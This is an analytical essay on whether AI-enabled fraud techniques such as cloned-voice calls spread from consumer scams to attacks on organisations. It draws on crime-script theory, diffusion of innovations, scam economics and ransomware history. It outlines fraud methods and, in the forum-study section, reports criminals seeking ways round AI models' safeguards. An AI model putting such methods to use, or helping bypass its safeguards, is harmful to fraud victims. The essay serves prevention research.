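# Consumer-platform abuse as an early warning of AI misuse against organisations

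## What would it mean for a technique to move from consumers to organisations?

Criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive both private individuals and organisations such as companies, banks and public bodies, often with many of the same tools. The same software can imitate a daughter or a chief executive, and the same language model can write to someone on a dating app or to an accounts department. Researchers, police forces and AI developers therefore have reason to ask whether one kind of crime contributes to the other, and in particular whether new methods appear against individuals first. If they do, organisations could treat abuse on dating apps, marketplaces and family phones as an early warning.

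In a 2026 case in California, callers cloned a daughter's voice, pretended to have kidnapped her and deceived her mother for five hours. The mother lost $5,400, according to 600 WREC's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026). In Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026), a marketing professor says a familiar voice lowers people's defences. She recommends that relatives agree on a safe word in advance and ask for it when a call seems wrong.

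In the other case, US prosecutors allege that three people took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) sketches such a scam, in which both callers' voices are fake. The managing director rings someone in accounts about a confidential deal and says that the firm's solicitors will be in touch. Ten minutes later, a solicitor rings with the bank details. The reported victims include a Missouri hospital system, which lost nearly $5 million, and a UK technology company, which lost about $11.5 million. None of the three has been convicted on these charges, which lawyers for one of them deny.

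In both cases someone acts on a voice because it seems to belong to a person they trust. The parent's phone is a consumer setting, a service or channel where the target is a private individual. The accounts department belongs to an organisational target, which is a company, bank, public body or charity that criminals attack through its staff, systems or procedures. Calling in a cloned voice is a technique, a reusable way of carrying out one step of a crime. The claim is that offenders use AI-enabled techniques first in consumer settings and later carry them over to organisational targets. If so, a platform or police force that sees a new technique spreading in scams against parents could tell finance directors to change how they approve payments before offenders use it on them.

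Consumer fraud is "low-stakes" only when measured by the single attempt. The UK company lost roughly two thousand times what the California mother lost, and a caller who fails with one parent can ring another. But US consumers together lost $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to a figure cited in *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), which is far more than the sum in the prosecutors' case. The gap between single cases is also smaller than the headlines suggest. UK figures put the average loss from fraud in a chief executive's name at over £10,000, according to *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models.

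The line between consumer and organisational abuse is blurred in practice. Criminals used a cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp message to move €95 million out of an Italian private bank, according to TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*. The bank's chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*). WhatsApp is a consumer service and the chairman is a private individual, but the target was the bank. The channel alone therefore does not determine which kind of abuse a case is, which depends on whose money and procedures the offender is after.

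### Four patterns that look alike

Suppose reports of AI impersonations of relatives begin in one year and reports of AI impersonations of executives begin in the next. At least four different chains of events could produce that sequence, or one easily mistaken for it.

The claim requires migration, meaning that people who learned, bought or copied the technique in a consumer setting later turned it on organisations. Dates cannot establish this without evidence linking the earlier crimes to the later ones. The link may be the offenders, if a gang's phones hold records of calls to parents from one year and to accountants from the next. It may be a supplier who built a voice service for family scams and then took on customers who attack firms. Or it may be a set of instructions that one person wrote for use against consumers and another adapted for use against organisations.

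Channels for such borrowing exist. Sundriyal and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dated February 2018 to January 2026, from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web discussion forum. They sorted the communities into six areas: technical capability, stolen data, fraud methods, forged identity, attacks on banks, and laundering. Of the 50,761 accounts, 71.6% wrote in only one area, but the 8.8% active in three or more produced 48.4% of the content. The people behind these more widely active accounts could plausibly carry methods from one area to another.

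That is evidence that a route exists, but not that techniques move along it from consumers to organisations. The study follows accounts across the functions of fraud, and an account that writes about both stolen cards and laundering has not necessarily moved from robbing individuals to robbing firms. The boards are also not divided by victim. One deals with exploiting retailers' refund policies and another with banks' defences, so methods for use against organisations circulate alongside the rest. To show migration on such a forum, a researcher would have to follow one method or one author from consumer victims to organisational ones and establish when each was targeted.

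Reverse migration is the movement of a technique from organisations to consumers. It needs the same evidence as migration, with the dates reversed. The two cases above would fit reverse migration better than migration, because prosecutors date the executive calls from 2024, while news of the California hoax came in October 2026. But these dates are weak evidence of which kind of call came first, since cloned-voice calls to families began before the California case and the prosecutors' case may not be the earliest of its kind.

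Under parallel adoption, criminals attack consumers and organisations at about the same time because the same tool became available to everyone. For example, a company releases a cheap voice-cloning service, and one group of criminals tries it on parents while another, with no contact with the first, tries it on accountants. The evidence would be attack dates that cluster around the tool's release and two groups of offenders who share only a supplier. A shared tool is also one of the signs of migration, but in migration the offenders who target consumers buy the tool first and their success draws in the others. Where adoption is parallel, the tool's release is a better warning than anything that happens to consumers.

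The last possibility is that the two crimes have no meaningful connection, and their order comes from chance or from how cases become public. Attacks on individuals far outnumber attacks on firms, and that alone can create an apparent sequence. If both began on the same day and proceeded at steady rates, with a hundred attempts on individuals becoming public for every one on a firm, the earliest known case would involve an individual about 99 times in 100, even if no attacker had learned from another. The bias grows if firms tend to keep their losses quiet. To rule out coincidence, an analyst has to compare rates, or at least the first several cases on each side, and know how each side reports.

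Consumer cases can warn a finance director under any of these histories, even if no offender ever moved from consumers to firms, provided that they come to light first often enough. The histories differ, however, in what they imply for policing. Under migration, police who close down a consumer fraud ring or its supplier also prevent later attacks on firms, whereas under parallel adoption the firms' attackers are unaffected. The history also bears on whether consumer cases will keep coming first. If they do so only because of numbers and reporting habits, they give no warning of a technique that suits firms better from the start.

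### Crime scripts

Whether a technique has moved depends on what counts as the same technique. Criminology offers a precise way to define this. In 1994, Derek Cornish's *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* proposed that analysts describe crimes as scripts. The idea came from cognitive science, where Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had used scripts to describe everyday routines such as eating at a restaurant (enter, order, eat, pay, leave). A crime script describes step by step how a type of crime is carried out, from preparation to exit. Each step is a scene with its own roles, props and locations, and the earlier scenes make the later ones possible.

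Cornish used a general sequence of scenes that analysts can fill in for any crime. The offender prepares, usually somewhere else, then enters the setting and waits for the right conditions or creates them. Some enabling actions follow, then the main act, its aftermath and the exit. Dehghanniri and Borrion's *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method* reproduces Robert Willison and Mikko Siponen's nine-scene version for insider fraud. The offender takes a job at the organisation (preparation) and so has authorised access (entry). He waits for colleagues to leave their offices, gets into their computers, opens the relevant programs and sets up a false customer account (four enabling scenes). He then authorises fictitious invoices (the main act), closes the application and leaves the system. The theft itself is one scene of the nine, and the organisation has a chance to interrupt each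 of the others.

Cornish wanted this detail because he wrote for situational crime prevention, which tries to make crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender's character. Its measures act on particular steps in a crime, so practitioners need to know those steps. Scripts exist at several levels of generality. Cornish's example starts with theft of property in general, then narrows to robbery, robbery from the person, and finally a single track, the subway mugging. He urged analysts to start with specific instances of a specific crime and to group them cautiously. He warned that grouping crimes by one or two shared features risks putting unlike crimes together and missing differences that matter for prevention.

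His warning applies to the question of migration. If we describe the kidnapping hoax and the fake chief executive as broadly as "deception for money", the technique has always been used against both consumers and organisations, so nothing can migrate. If we describe them in full detail, they share almost nothing, so there is no common technique to migrate. The claim that a technique has migrated is testable only at an intermediate level of detail, that of scenes.

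Cornish thought of scripts as flexible. A restaurant wants its customers to succeed, but an offender works in a hostile setting among people who are unwilling or unaware that they are taking part. Most of the offender's work is overcoming obstacles, so experienced offenders have alternatives ready. Cornish illustrated this with the "script permutator", a row of cubes in which each cube is a scene and each face is one way of playing it. His example was "ringing", the theft and disguise of cars for resale, which has five scenes: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. With two ways of playing each scene, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible routes. Ten scenes with three options each would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Only a few combinations work well enough to become routine, but the others remain available when circumstances change.

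Data on real scams show this mixture of routine and improvisation. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 571 Korean phone-scam cases in which callers posed as prosecutors. They labelled the intent behind each of the scammers' utterances, then separated scripted moves from improvised ones by testing which intents followed one another more often than chance would predict. The study's simulated call has five stages: a fake case, the victim's alleged part in it, the staging of a recorded investigation, a request for financial information, and a summons. Applying the same procedure to recordings of calls to companies would test fairly directly whether the callers work from a consumer script.

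Cornish also described how expertise travels between crimes. In the 1980s some "phone phreaks", who had learned to use the telephone network covertly and for free, moved on to computer hacking, where that skill helped them reach distant machines. Joyriders in Britain began burning the cars they had stolen. Cornish suggested that they may have borrowed the practice from armed robbers or terrorists, who burn vehicles to destroy forensic evidence, though the joyriders probably did it more for excitement. A scene can therefore serve a different purpose when other offenders adopt it. Because offenders pass methods on as procedures, by word of mouth or through the news, he recommended studying the diffusion of innovations, the field that examines how new ideas and tools spread through a population.

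Some twenty years later, other criminologists refined the concept in two ways that help here. First, they separated competence, the know-how an offender could draw on, from performance, what the offender does on a given occasion. Investigators observe only performances, so if one cloned-voice call targets a parent and another targets an accountant, they need further evidence to show that the same know-how lies behind both. Offenders acquire competence through practice, imitation, instruction, or a tool that does the difficult part for them, so these are the places to look for the links that migration requires. Second, the criminologists treated a crime as a clash of scripts, in which the offender's routine meets that of a guard, a bank or a victim. For example, the offender may give a plausible answer to a challenge or hide from surveillance. A technique that works against one defender's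 routine may therefore fail against another's.

Scripts have a weakness as evidence because each is an analyst's reconstruction, and another analyst might divide the same crime into different scenes. Dehghanniri and Borrion searched the literature, found 473 studies and identified 83 with details of how researchers build scripts. Several of these mentioned the need to evaluate a finished script, but none explicitly addressed how to do it.

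### A romance scam and an executive impersonation, side by side

Mai and colleagues divide fraud and related cybercrime into six stages at which a criminal might seek help from AI, and these stages can be used for the comparison. They based the stages on UK fraud law and records of past incidents, and law-enforcement and policy experts checked them against their own experience. Planning and preparation means choosing a method and victim. Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance means researching the target. Falsification means impersonating a trusted person or organisation, or faking documents, profiles and websites. Engagement and execution runs from first contact to the handover of money or information. Evasion means adapting to avoid detection, and scaling means reaching more victims.

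The researchers then applied the six stages to romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft, and wrote two prompts per stage to test how much AI models would help. In most cases the models gave little help unless someone had removed their safeguards. The researchers withhold the detailed mapping for security reasons, but their definitions and published accounts of the two crimes are enough for an outline.

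| Stage | Romance scam | Executive impersonation | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a kind of victim, a dating service and a story | Choose a firm and a payment it might plausibly make | Little |
| Reconnaissance | Study one person's public profiles | Learn who runs the firm, who can pay, and how the executive talks and writes | Searching public material about a person |
| Falsification | Invent a person, with pictures and a past | Copy a real person whom the employee knows | Software for faces, voices and text |
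| Engagement | Build trust over a long private exchange, then ask for money | Press for a quick, confidential payment | Urgency, secrecy and supporting characters |
| Evasion | Avoid removal by the platform and alerts at the victim's bank | Avoid the firm's own checks and alerts at its bank | Some experience of bank alerts |
| Scaling | Hold many conversations at once | Research each new firm afresh | Automated writing |

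Falsification carries over best. A criminal who can produce a convincing voice can produce any voice of which a sample exists, and the software works the same way whoever is listening. The match is still imperfect, because the romance scammer invents a stranger while the impersonator copies someone familiar. The kidnapping hoax is closer to the executive call than the romance scam is, because the hoax and the call both copy a known voice and depend on the victim acting before checking. How much seems to carry over therefore depends on which consumer crime an analyst takes as the forerunner.

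Reconnaissance carries over in part. For fraud on individuals, *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) describes offenders who study public social media behaviour to find vulnerable people. For executive fraud, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) describes attackers collecting voice samples, video and writing habits, and mapping relationships within the organisation. Finding recordings of a person's voice online is much the same task for a student as for a finance director, but working out who can release a payment, and who that employee reports to, has no real equivalent in dating-app fraud.

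The two crimes also differ in the length of the engagement, which Mai and colleagues list among the features that distinguish one fraud from another, since one needs a relationship and the other a short burst of pressure. But they share some tactics. *When AI Agents Collude Online* describes fraud groups that send co-ordinated messages from several "concerned roles" and invent endorsements from authorities. The fake solicitor who rings after the fake managing director serves the same purpose, as does the fake prosecutor in the Korean calls, although he acts alone.

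The two scripts diverge at the payment stage. The victim of a romance scam owns the money and can usually send it alone, perhaps after a query from the bank. An employee spends the firm's money under rules that may require a second signature or a call back to a known number. Heaton attributes the success of the alleged $129 million fraud to this stage. The fakes did not have to be perfect, because the payment process allowed a convincing voice to authorise a transfer, and the second voice was there to stop anyone checking. A criminal who had cloned the voices of a thousand daughters would know nothing about that process. He would have to learn it, buy the information from an insider or recruit someone who already understood it.

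When something moves from consumers to organisations, it is usually one scene of a crime and seldom the whole crime. In Cornish's model, that scene is played in a new way while the others stay the same. For example, criminals can already impersonate an executive by email, so a cloned voice gives them a new way to play one scene of an existing fraud. The Dread study is consistent with this pattern for AI in general. Sundriyal and colleagues found that generative AI had saturated the boards where people exchange knowledge but had left the boards for the operational stages largely untouched.

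A warning from consumer settings can therefore cover only part of what a firm needs to know. It can learn from news of cloned voices fooling parents that a voice no longer proves identity, but not which employees criminals will call or which approval rule they will try to get round. To learn that, the firm has to look at its own procedures and at attacks on other firms.

### Lead time

The value of any such warning depends on its lead time, which is the time between the first detectable use of a technique against consumers and the first use against organisations. A use is detectable if it left a trace that someone could have found, such as a complaint to the police or a run of similar messages on a platform, even if nobody noticed it then. If the technique is used against organisations first, the lead time is negative. Under parallel adoption, it should be around zero.

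Usable lead time is the time left after someone has detected the signal, confirmed it and passed it on, and organisations have changed their defences. It can be much shorter than the total lead time. If a technique leaves its first trace in January, nobody notices until April and the first firm falls victim in June, the lead time is five months, but only two remain for confirming the signal, passing it on and changing defences.

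Scenes move separately, so each has its own lead time. For the cloned voice, the lead time starts with the first traceable call to a family. Getting round a firm's payment approval has no such starting date, because that scene has no consumer version. The closest equivalent is a bank's query about an unusual transfer, but that tests a different person under different rules.

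## Why would offenders start with consumers, and why might they not?

There is a lead time only if offenders have some reason to try a new technique on private individuals before they try it on companies. Most of the plausible reasons concern the consequences of failure, which are milder for an offender who targets a parent than for one who targets a finance department. The main reason to expect the opposite order is that companies have far more money to steal, and some techniques are too expensive to use on anyone else.

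### Practising where failure is cheap

A criminal who has just bought voice-cloning software does not know how convincing the copies are, which story works best or how soon a victim becomes suspicious. He can find out only by making calls. He loses a few minutes if a parent hangs up, but an accountant who does so may also warn her colleagues and the firm's bank, which wastes the time he spent identifying her and may end his chances with that firm.

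An offender also needs successes to learn from. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a paper on email fraud, that an offender who picks his targets must know what distinguishes people who will pay from people who will not, but can learn this only by finding many who pay. Where such people are rare, he may never find enough of them. If a method works on one parent in fifty, a caller gets about twenty successes in a thousand calls. If it works on one firm in two hundred, a thousand attempts give about five, and few criminals could research a thousand firms.

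Individuals are also usually easier to practise on, because they don't have payment rules as firms do. But firms' defences are not always better. In 2015, teenagers stole customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider, using a method older than they were, as Collier and Clayton (2022) recount in *A "sophisticated attack"?*. The teenagers did not need to practise on consumers first, because TalkTalk had neglected basic security, for which the regulator fined it £400,000.

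Collier and Clayton's description of other beginners fits the consumer-first idea better. The "beginner hacking" sections of criminal forums deal mostly with romance scams, petty fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, and their readers can just about use a paid service or follow a guide. In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire copied the website of a gift-voucher seller and bought Google adverts that placed his version above the real one. Police later found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000. Collier and Clayton regard the crime as ordinary. They argue that most people in cybercrime learn the skills of running a small business, such as marketing and dealing with customers. Those skills would work equally well against firms, but Collier and Clayton do not track whether individuals move from targeting consumers to targeting firms.

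Techniques can also spread beyond the people who developed them. Especially successful criminal groups sometimes automate part of their routine and sell it as a service. Buyers do not need to understand how the service works, and they tend to move into whatever crime has become easy enough for them. Techniques used against consumers could reach organisations this way, through a supplier.

According to Collier and Clayton, however, academics, security professionals and states discover most new types of attack, and toolmakers package them later. Toolmakers also serve people who attack organisations directly, for instance by selling software that overloads a website or encrypts a company's files. A seller who starts from published research can offer a tool on the same day to people who attack consumers and people who attack organisations. Both groups would then adopt it in parallel, with no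 consumer stage first.

### How new methods spread among offenders

Diffusion of innovations theory explains more generally who takes up a new method and when. Everett Rogers developed it from the early 1960s, and its main subjects have included farming, public health and communication technology. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applies it to criminals' use of AI. In Rogers's account, a person learns that an innovation exists, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and then confirms or reverses the decision. Other people's experience matters at every stage because the person cannot be sure what the innovation is worth.

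Rogers held that five perceived attributes affect how fast people adopt something new. They can be applied to cloned voices used against consumers and organisations, but this is an inference that no study has measured.

- Relative advantage is the gain over existing methods. AI saves most where human labour was the main expense, as in mass telephone fraud, but a firm's larger payments may make even a small improvement worth buying.
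- Compatibility is the fit with the adopter's needs and habits. A gang that rings pensioners will probably use a cloned voice to ring more pensioners, and one that sends false invoices will use it to back them up.
- Complexity is the difficulty of understanding and using the innovation. A consumer fraud is simpler because it involves no approval rules to learn.
- Trialability is the ease of experimenting with it. This favours consumers most clearly, since an offender can make a hundred calls to parents in the time that one approach to a firm may take.
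- Observability is how easily others can see the results. Mass fraud leaves many examples to copy, but a single theft of millions from a company attracts attention too.

Two of the five favour consumers, and the others could point either way.

Rogers also divided adopters by timing. Innovators make up the first 2.5%, early adopters the next 13.5%, the early majority 34%, the late majority 34% and laggards the last 16%. Cumulative adoption then follows an S-shaped curve. The shares are only indicative, and they classify offenders by when they adopt a tool, not by whom they target. If the innovators are experienced criminals who already attack companies, they will use a new tool against companies first. The theory therefore can't predict that offenders will start with consumers without evidence about whom the innovators target.

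Criminologists have made little use of the theory. Dupont and colleagues cite a few exceptions, including work on subprime lending fraud and on hacking among young people. In a 2011 study of students who downloaded music illegally, personal contact had influenced 80% of them to start. If fraud techniques spread in the same way, they should pass from fraud against consumers to fraud against organisations mainly where the two groups of offenders know each other.

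In a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding the Impact of Hacker Innovation upon IS Security Countermeasures*, Zadig (2016) traced how techniques, including attacks on website databases and the use of Bitcoin, spread through four hacker communities. The member who introduced a technique, senior members and members who wrote tutorials all influenced whether others adopted it. The factors that mattered most were compatibility, complexity and image, meaning the change in standing that a member gains by adopting the technique. Trialability, or how easily a technique can be tried out before it is adopted, was not among them. Wanting to improve their image may even lead hackers to target organisations rather than consumers, since breaking into a well-known company presumably impresses other hackers more than cheating a pensioner does.

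Lacoste and Tremblay's *Crime and Innovation*, a chapter in Smith and Cornish's edited volume *Theory for Practice in Situational Crime Prevention* (2003), combines the study of innovation with crime scripts to analyse cheque forgery. Cheque forgery suits that approach because the same method of forging can cost an account holder, a shop or a bank money. When payment cards spread, card fraud became the larger worry as concern about cheques declined, but most card offenders had probably not moved over from cheques. The introduction to Knutsson and Kuhlhorn's study of cheque fraud cites 1986 research by Tremblay suggesting that most were responding to opportunities the new cards created. When one type of fraud follows another, the same offenders are therefore not necessarily behind both.

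### What forum members said about AI in 2025

Dupont and colleagues tested the theory on offenders' own conversations, using posts that the company Flare Systems collects from criminal forums, marketplaces and messaging channels. They used Flare's search tool, which relies on a language model, to ask how people discuss AI and its malicious uses. It returned 12,707 discussion threads from 1 January to 31 July 2025. The researchers reviewed a machine-written summary of each thread and kept 163, which held 2,264 messages by 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Four forums (XSS, BreachForums, Dread and Exploit.in) supplied 126 of the 163 threads.

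Most of the threads the researchers excluded were about AI-made pornography and non-consensual intimate images, promised automatic profits from cryptocurrency, or only listed free AI tools. The researchers coded the remaining threads by hand. They took many codes from Rogers's five stages of decision and added others when a pattern recurred. This produced sixteen codes in six themes, four of which the paper discusses. They also rated the technical level of each conversation, judging 39.9% low, 28.2% medium and 31.9% high.

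The most common theme, with 24.4% of occurrences, was the misuse of ordinary commercial AI. Contributors compared models, looked for ways around their safeguards and traded stolen subscriptions. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 threads about legal tools, and DeepSeek came up in 17. DeepSeek is an open-weight model, which people can run on their own machines. Contributors valued open-weight models for their privacy and looser restrictions, but some thought they were much weaker than the commercial ones.

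A market in AI tools built for crime made up about 23%. Fifty threads mentioned 27 such products, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced members dismissed several of them as scams or as renamed commercial chatbots. This suggests that some sellers package a tool before there is proof that it works and hope that somebody buys it.

Dupont and colleagues describe offenders adapting AI to their own purposes, which they call re-invention. Some wanted call-centre assistants that would speak to victims in a synthetic voice with a familiar local accent. Others proposed a chatbot for rehearsing deceptions aimed at particular organisations, or an AI agent that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. Offenders were thus sharing ideas for attacking companies at the same time as ideas for attacking individuals. The researchers thought AI showed more promise for scams and social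 engineering (manipulating people) than for writing malicious software.

The remaining theme, at 17.6%, was doubt about AI. About half of it was scepticism that AI was as useful as people claimed, including complaints that its code was full of mistakes and that it could not handle complex tasks. Other contributors thought that AI-written posts were lowering the quality of the forums, or feared that AI companies would pass their questions to the police. Some suspected that a criminal tool might send their stolen data to its maker. A few rejected AI altogether, and one programmer wondered whether his scepticism was a way of protecting his job.

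Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, confined to a small core of innovators. AI models have since become far better at writing code, so the complaints about faulty programs are probably the most outdated. The distrust of sellers and the fear of surveillance do not depend on what the models can do.

The researchers acknowledge that some contributors may have been police officers or security analysts posing as criminals to keep their access. Offenders may also keep their most valuable methods to themselves, in which case public threads would show common knowledge and miss the most important innovations. The search tool may have missed slang, especially in languages other than English.

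The exclusion of sexual imagery is a larger problem for judging whether innovators turned to consumers or to organisations first. The researchers considered such threads peripheral because they came mainly from low-level hacking forums, but those forums are where a technique that began against private individuals might first appear. They also did not sort threads by type of victim, so their figures cannot show which came first.

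### The profit on an attempt

An economic argument gives clearer predictions, because it starts from what an attempt costs and what it brings in. An offender who wants money must choose a target, deceive or break into it and turn the result into cash. In Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, an attack is sustainable only if the average gain over all attempts, failures included, exceeds the average cost. If p is the probability of success, V the payoff from a success and c the cost of an attempt, the expected profit per attempt is

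pV − c.

The cost has to cover finding the victim and cashing out as well as the deception itself.

Suppose, for illustration, that 0.5% of attempts on organisations succeed and each success brings in $100,000, while 2% of attempts on consumers succeed and each success brings in $2,000. Before costs, an attempt would then bring in an average of $500 from an organisation and $40 from a consumer.

| Cost per attempt | Expected profit per organisation | Expected profit per consumer |
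|---|---|---|
| $300 | $200 | −$260 |
| $5 | $495 | $35 |

Only organisations are worth attacking when an attempt costs $300, which might pay for several hours of a skilled caller's time, but consumers become worth attacking too when the cost falls to $5. An organisation still brings in more per attempt, but the offender can reach far more consumers. If he can attack 100,000 consumers or 100 organisations, he can expect $3.5 million from the consumers and $49,500 from the organisations. He would make more from organisations only if he could attack more than about 7,000 of them at the same cost and success rate.

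Herley's paper on Nigerian scammers restates this condition as a threshold. Attacking everyone is profitable if more than c/V of the people targeted would yield money. If 1% would, a successful attack must earn a net gain of 99 times the cost of a failed one to break even. In the example above, where an attempt costs $300, the break-even rate is 15% for consumers and 0.3% for organisations. The example assumes that 2% of consumers and 0.5% of organisations pay, so only attacks on organisations are profitable.

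This also explains the paper's title. Replying to each person who answers a scam email takes work, so the sender wants only the most credulous to answer, and an absurd story puts off everyone else. If AI can hold those conversations for almost nothing, the sender has less reason to discourage doubters and can tell a more believable story. That would widen the pool of consumers worth attacking.

Consumers look like better targets for a beginner than the table suggests, because averages don't show the risk of earning nothing. With a 0.5% success rate, someone who approaches 100 organisations at $300 each spends $30,000 and has a 61% chance of no success at all. Approaching 100 consumers at $5 each costs $500, and the chance of no success is 13%. An established gang can survive a long run of failures while it waits for one large payment, but a teenager probably cannot, and so has a reason to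 start with consumers even where organisations pay better on average.

### Mass and targeted attacks

The cost of an attempt depends largely on whether someone has to work on each victim. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, calls an attack scalable if reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much, and non-scalable if it costs twice as much. Spam is scalable because, once the sender has his equipment, ten million phishing emails cost barely more to send than five million (*The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's work). Fraud that relies on researching or talking to each person is non-scalable.

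Herley's 2010 paper gives the example of a campaign of 350 million spam emails that earned $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 targets. Personal attention makes deception more effective. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones 72%, but a 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. To earn as much as the mass attacker, the targeted attacker needs advantages in success rate and payoff per victim that, multiplied together, equal the difference in reach. If she reaches 10,000 times fewer people but takes 1,000 times more from each victim, her success rate must be ten times higher.

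She therefore has to find and recognise unusually valuable targets. As *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* puts it, value must be both visible and very concentrated. Valuable individuals are hard to recognise. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in twenty attempts. She then needs a sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among the rest. Firms are easier to sort because many publish their turnover and the names of their directors. This gives attackers a reason to target organisations from the start when each attack takes individual effort.

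AI could move some frauds from the non-scalable group to the scalable one. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may open an occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. Software that reads public posts might cut that cost sharply. The automated callers advertised on the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied would do the same for the cost of conversation, if they worked as well as their sellers promised. These techniques should spread first among consumers, where the number of targets matters most. They should also be easier to notice than most, because anything that reaches millions of people leaves many traces.

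Collecting money from many consumers can be harder than collecting it from one company. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who use stolen bank passwords rely on money mules, who receive the money and send it on by a route the bank cannot reverse. According to *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce, and the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft. In the example of 100,000 consumers, 2,000 would pay. If each payment had to pass through a mule, the offender would need at least a thousand mules, compared with one for a single company. Offenders avoid this problem when victims send cryptocurrency or gift cards themselves, but where accounts to receive money are scarce, offenders have a reason to use them for large thefts.

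Competition may eventually push offenders from consumers towards organisations. When anyone can automate an attack, many people do, and Herley (2010) argues that the value of what they steal then falls. In the $5 example, if crowding and public awareness cut the consumer success rate from 2% to 0.2%, the average taking would drop to $4, an average loss of $1 per attempt. Attempts on organisations would still bring in $495 each if their success rate held up. Offenders who had learned the technique on consumers would then have the skill and the motive to change targets. This is the most direct economic route to migration, and it depends on firms remaining unprepared while consumers become wary.

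### The prediction and what would refute it

In the model, techniques with a high cost per attempt start with organisations and cheap ones start with consumers. On the illustrative figures, nobody uses a technique that costs more than $500 per attempt, only organisations are worth attacking between $500 and $40, and consumers become profitable too below $40. A technique that becomes cheaper over time will therefore reach organisations first and consumers later, the reverse of the order needed for an early warning. This could be common, since AI tools often start out expensive or difficult to operate. Consumer abuse should come first mainly for techniques that are already cheap when criminals get hold of them.

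Offenders should also try unreliable techniques on consumers first, but only if failing against an organisation loses them money beyond the cost of the attempt. Suppose an early version of a tool costs $1 per attempt and works a tenth as often as the figures above assume. The expected profit is then $49 per organisation and $3 per consumer, so organisations are still the better target. But if each failed attempt on a firm costs the offender another $60, because it wastes his research or alerts the firm's bank, he loses about $11 per organisation. He loses nothing extra when a parent hangs up, so his expected profit per consumer is still $3. Offenders therefore use unreliable tools on consumers first when firms notice failed attempts and act on them. Where firms ignore failed attempts, offenders can practise on them as well.

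Testing the prediction requires an estimate of how much money and work each technique took when it was first used, based on things such as software prices and hours spent. An analyst who infers this from the order of the victims will always find that the prediction holds. Several techniques that took hours of skilled work per attempt, but still became established against consumers before organisations, would be strong evidence against it. So would several cheap tools that offenders used on firms first, or on both groups at once. A single exception would prove little, because offenders differ in money and experience.

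A cheap technique appearing first among consumers is weak support for the prediction, because the large number of consumer cases would favour that order even if the prediction were wrong. A costly technique appearing first in a company is stronger support, because it happens despite that bias. The model covers only crimes committed for money, so it does not apply to a schoolboy who makes a sexual image of a classmate.

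## Did techniques move this way before AI?

Some offenders moved from targeting consumers to targeting organisations long before they had AI. The cases that look most like this are ransomware, the fraud groups that took up business email compromise, phone number theft and the Mirai botnet. Court filings, government reports and academic measurements date many of the events but give much less evidence of who learned from whom. The estimated time between the consumer and organisational attacks often depends on which early case an analyst picks.

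### Ransomware

Ransomware locks a computer or scrambles its files and demands payment to undo the damage. Criminals used Reveton, an early example, mainly on home users. According to the UK's National Crime Agency, Zain Qaiser, a computer science student from Essex, helped a Russian-speaking crime group spread it from at least September 2012. He bought advertising space on pornographic websites, and people who clicked on the group's adverts landed on a site that infected vulnerable computers. The browser then locked and showed a message, supposedly from the police, demanding a fine of $300 to $1,000.

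Malwarebytes' *How police caught the UK's most notorious porn ransomware baron* (2019) dates the FBI's public warning about Reveton to August 2012, less than a year after the ransomware was discovered. Reveton brought in about $400,000 a month between 2012 and 2014, according to SC Media. At Reveton's ransom prices, between about 400 and 1,300 people must have paid each month.

Most ransomware between 2006 and 2014 was crude. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) analysed 1,359 samples from 15 families that circulated in those years, and found that many only locked the screen or used superficial methods to encrypt and delete files. That could frighten someone at home, but a company's technicians could probably undo much of the damage.

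Attacks designed for organisations came later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), two men in Iran finished the first working version of a program called SamSam in December 2015 and used it on a business in Mercer County, New Jersey, on 11 January 2016. This was three years and five months after the FBI's warning about Reveton. Prosecutors allege that by November 2018 the pair had attacked more than 200 organisations, including hospitals, city governments and companies, and collected more than $6 million.

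SamSam's attacks on organisations clearly resembled Reveton's attacks on consumers in only one step, the demand for money to get a computer back. The men behind SamSam researched potential victims online, and looked up Kansas Heart Hospital's website three days before they broke into its network. They often got in through known flaws in server software, so nobody had to click on an advert. Then they explored the network, for weeks in the early attacks and sometimes for only a few hours by 2018. They installed SamSam on as many machines as they could and encrypted them all at once, backups included, usually outside working hours. Each victim had its own payment page, often with a countdown to the deletion of the decryption keys.

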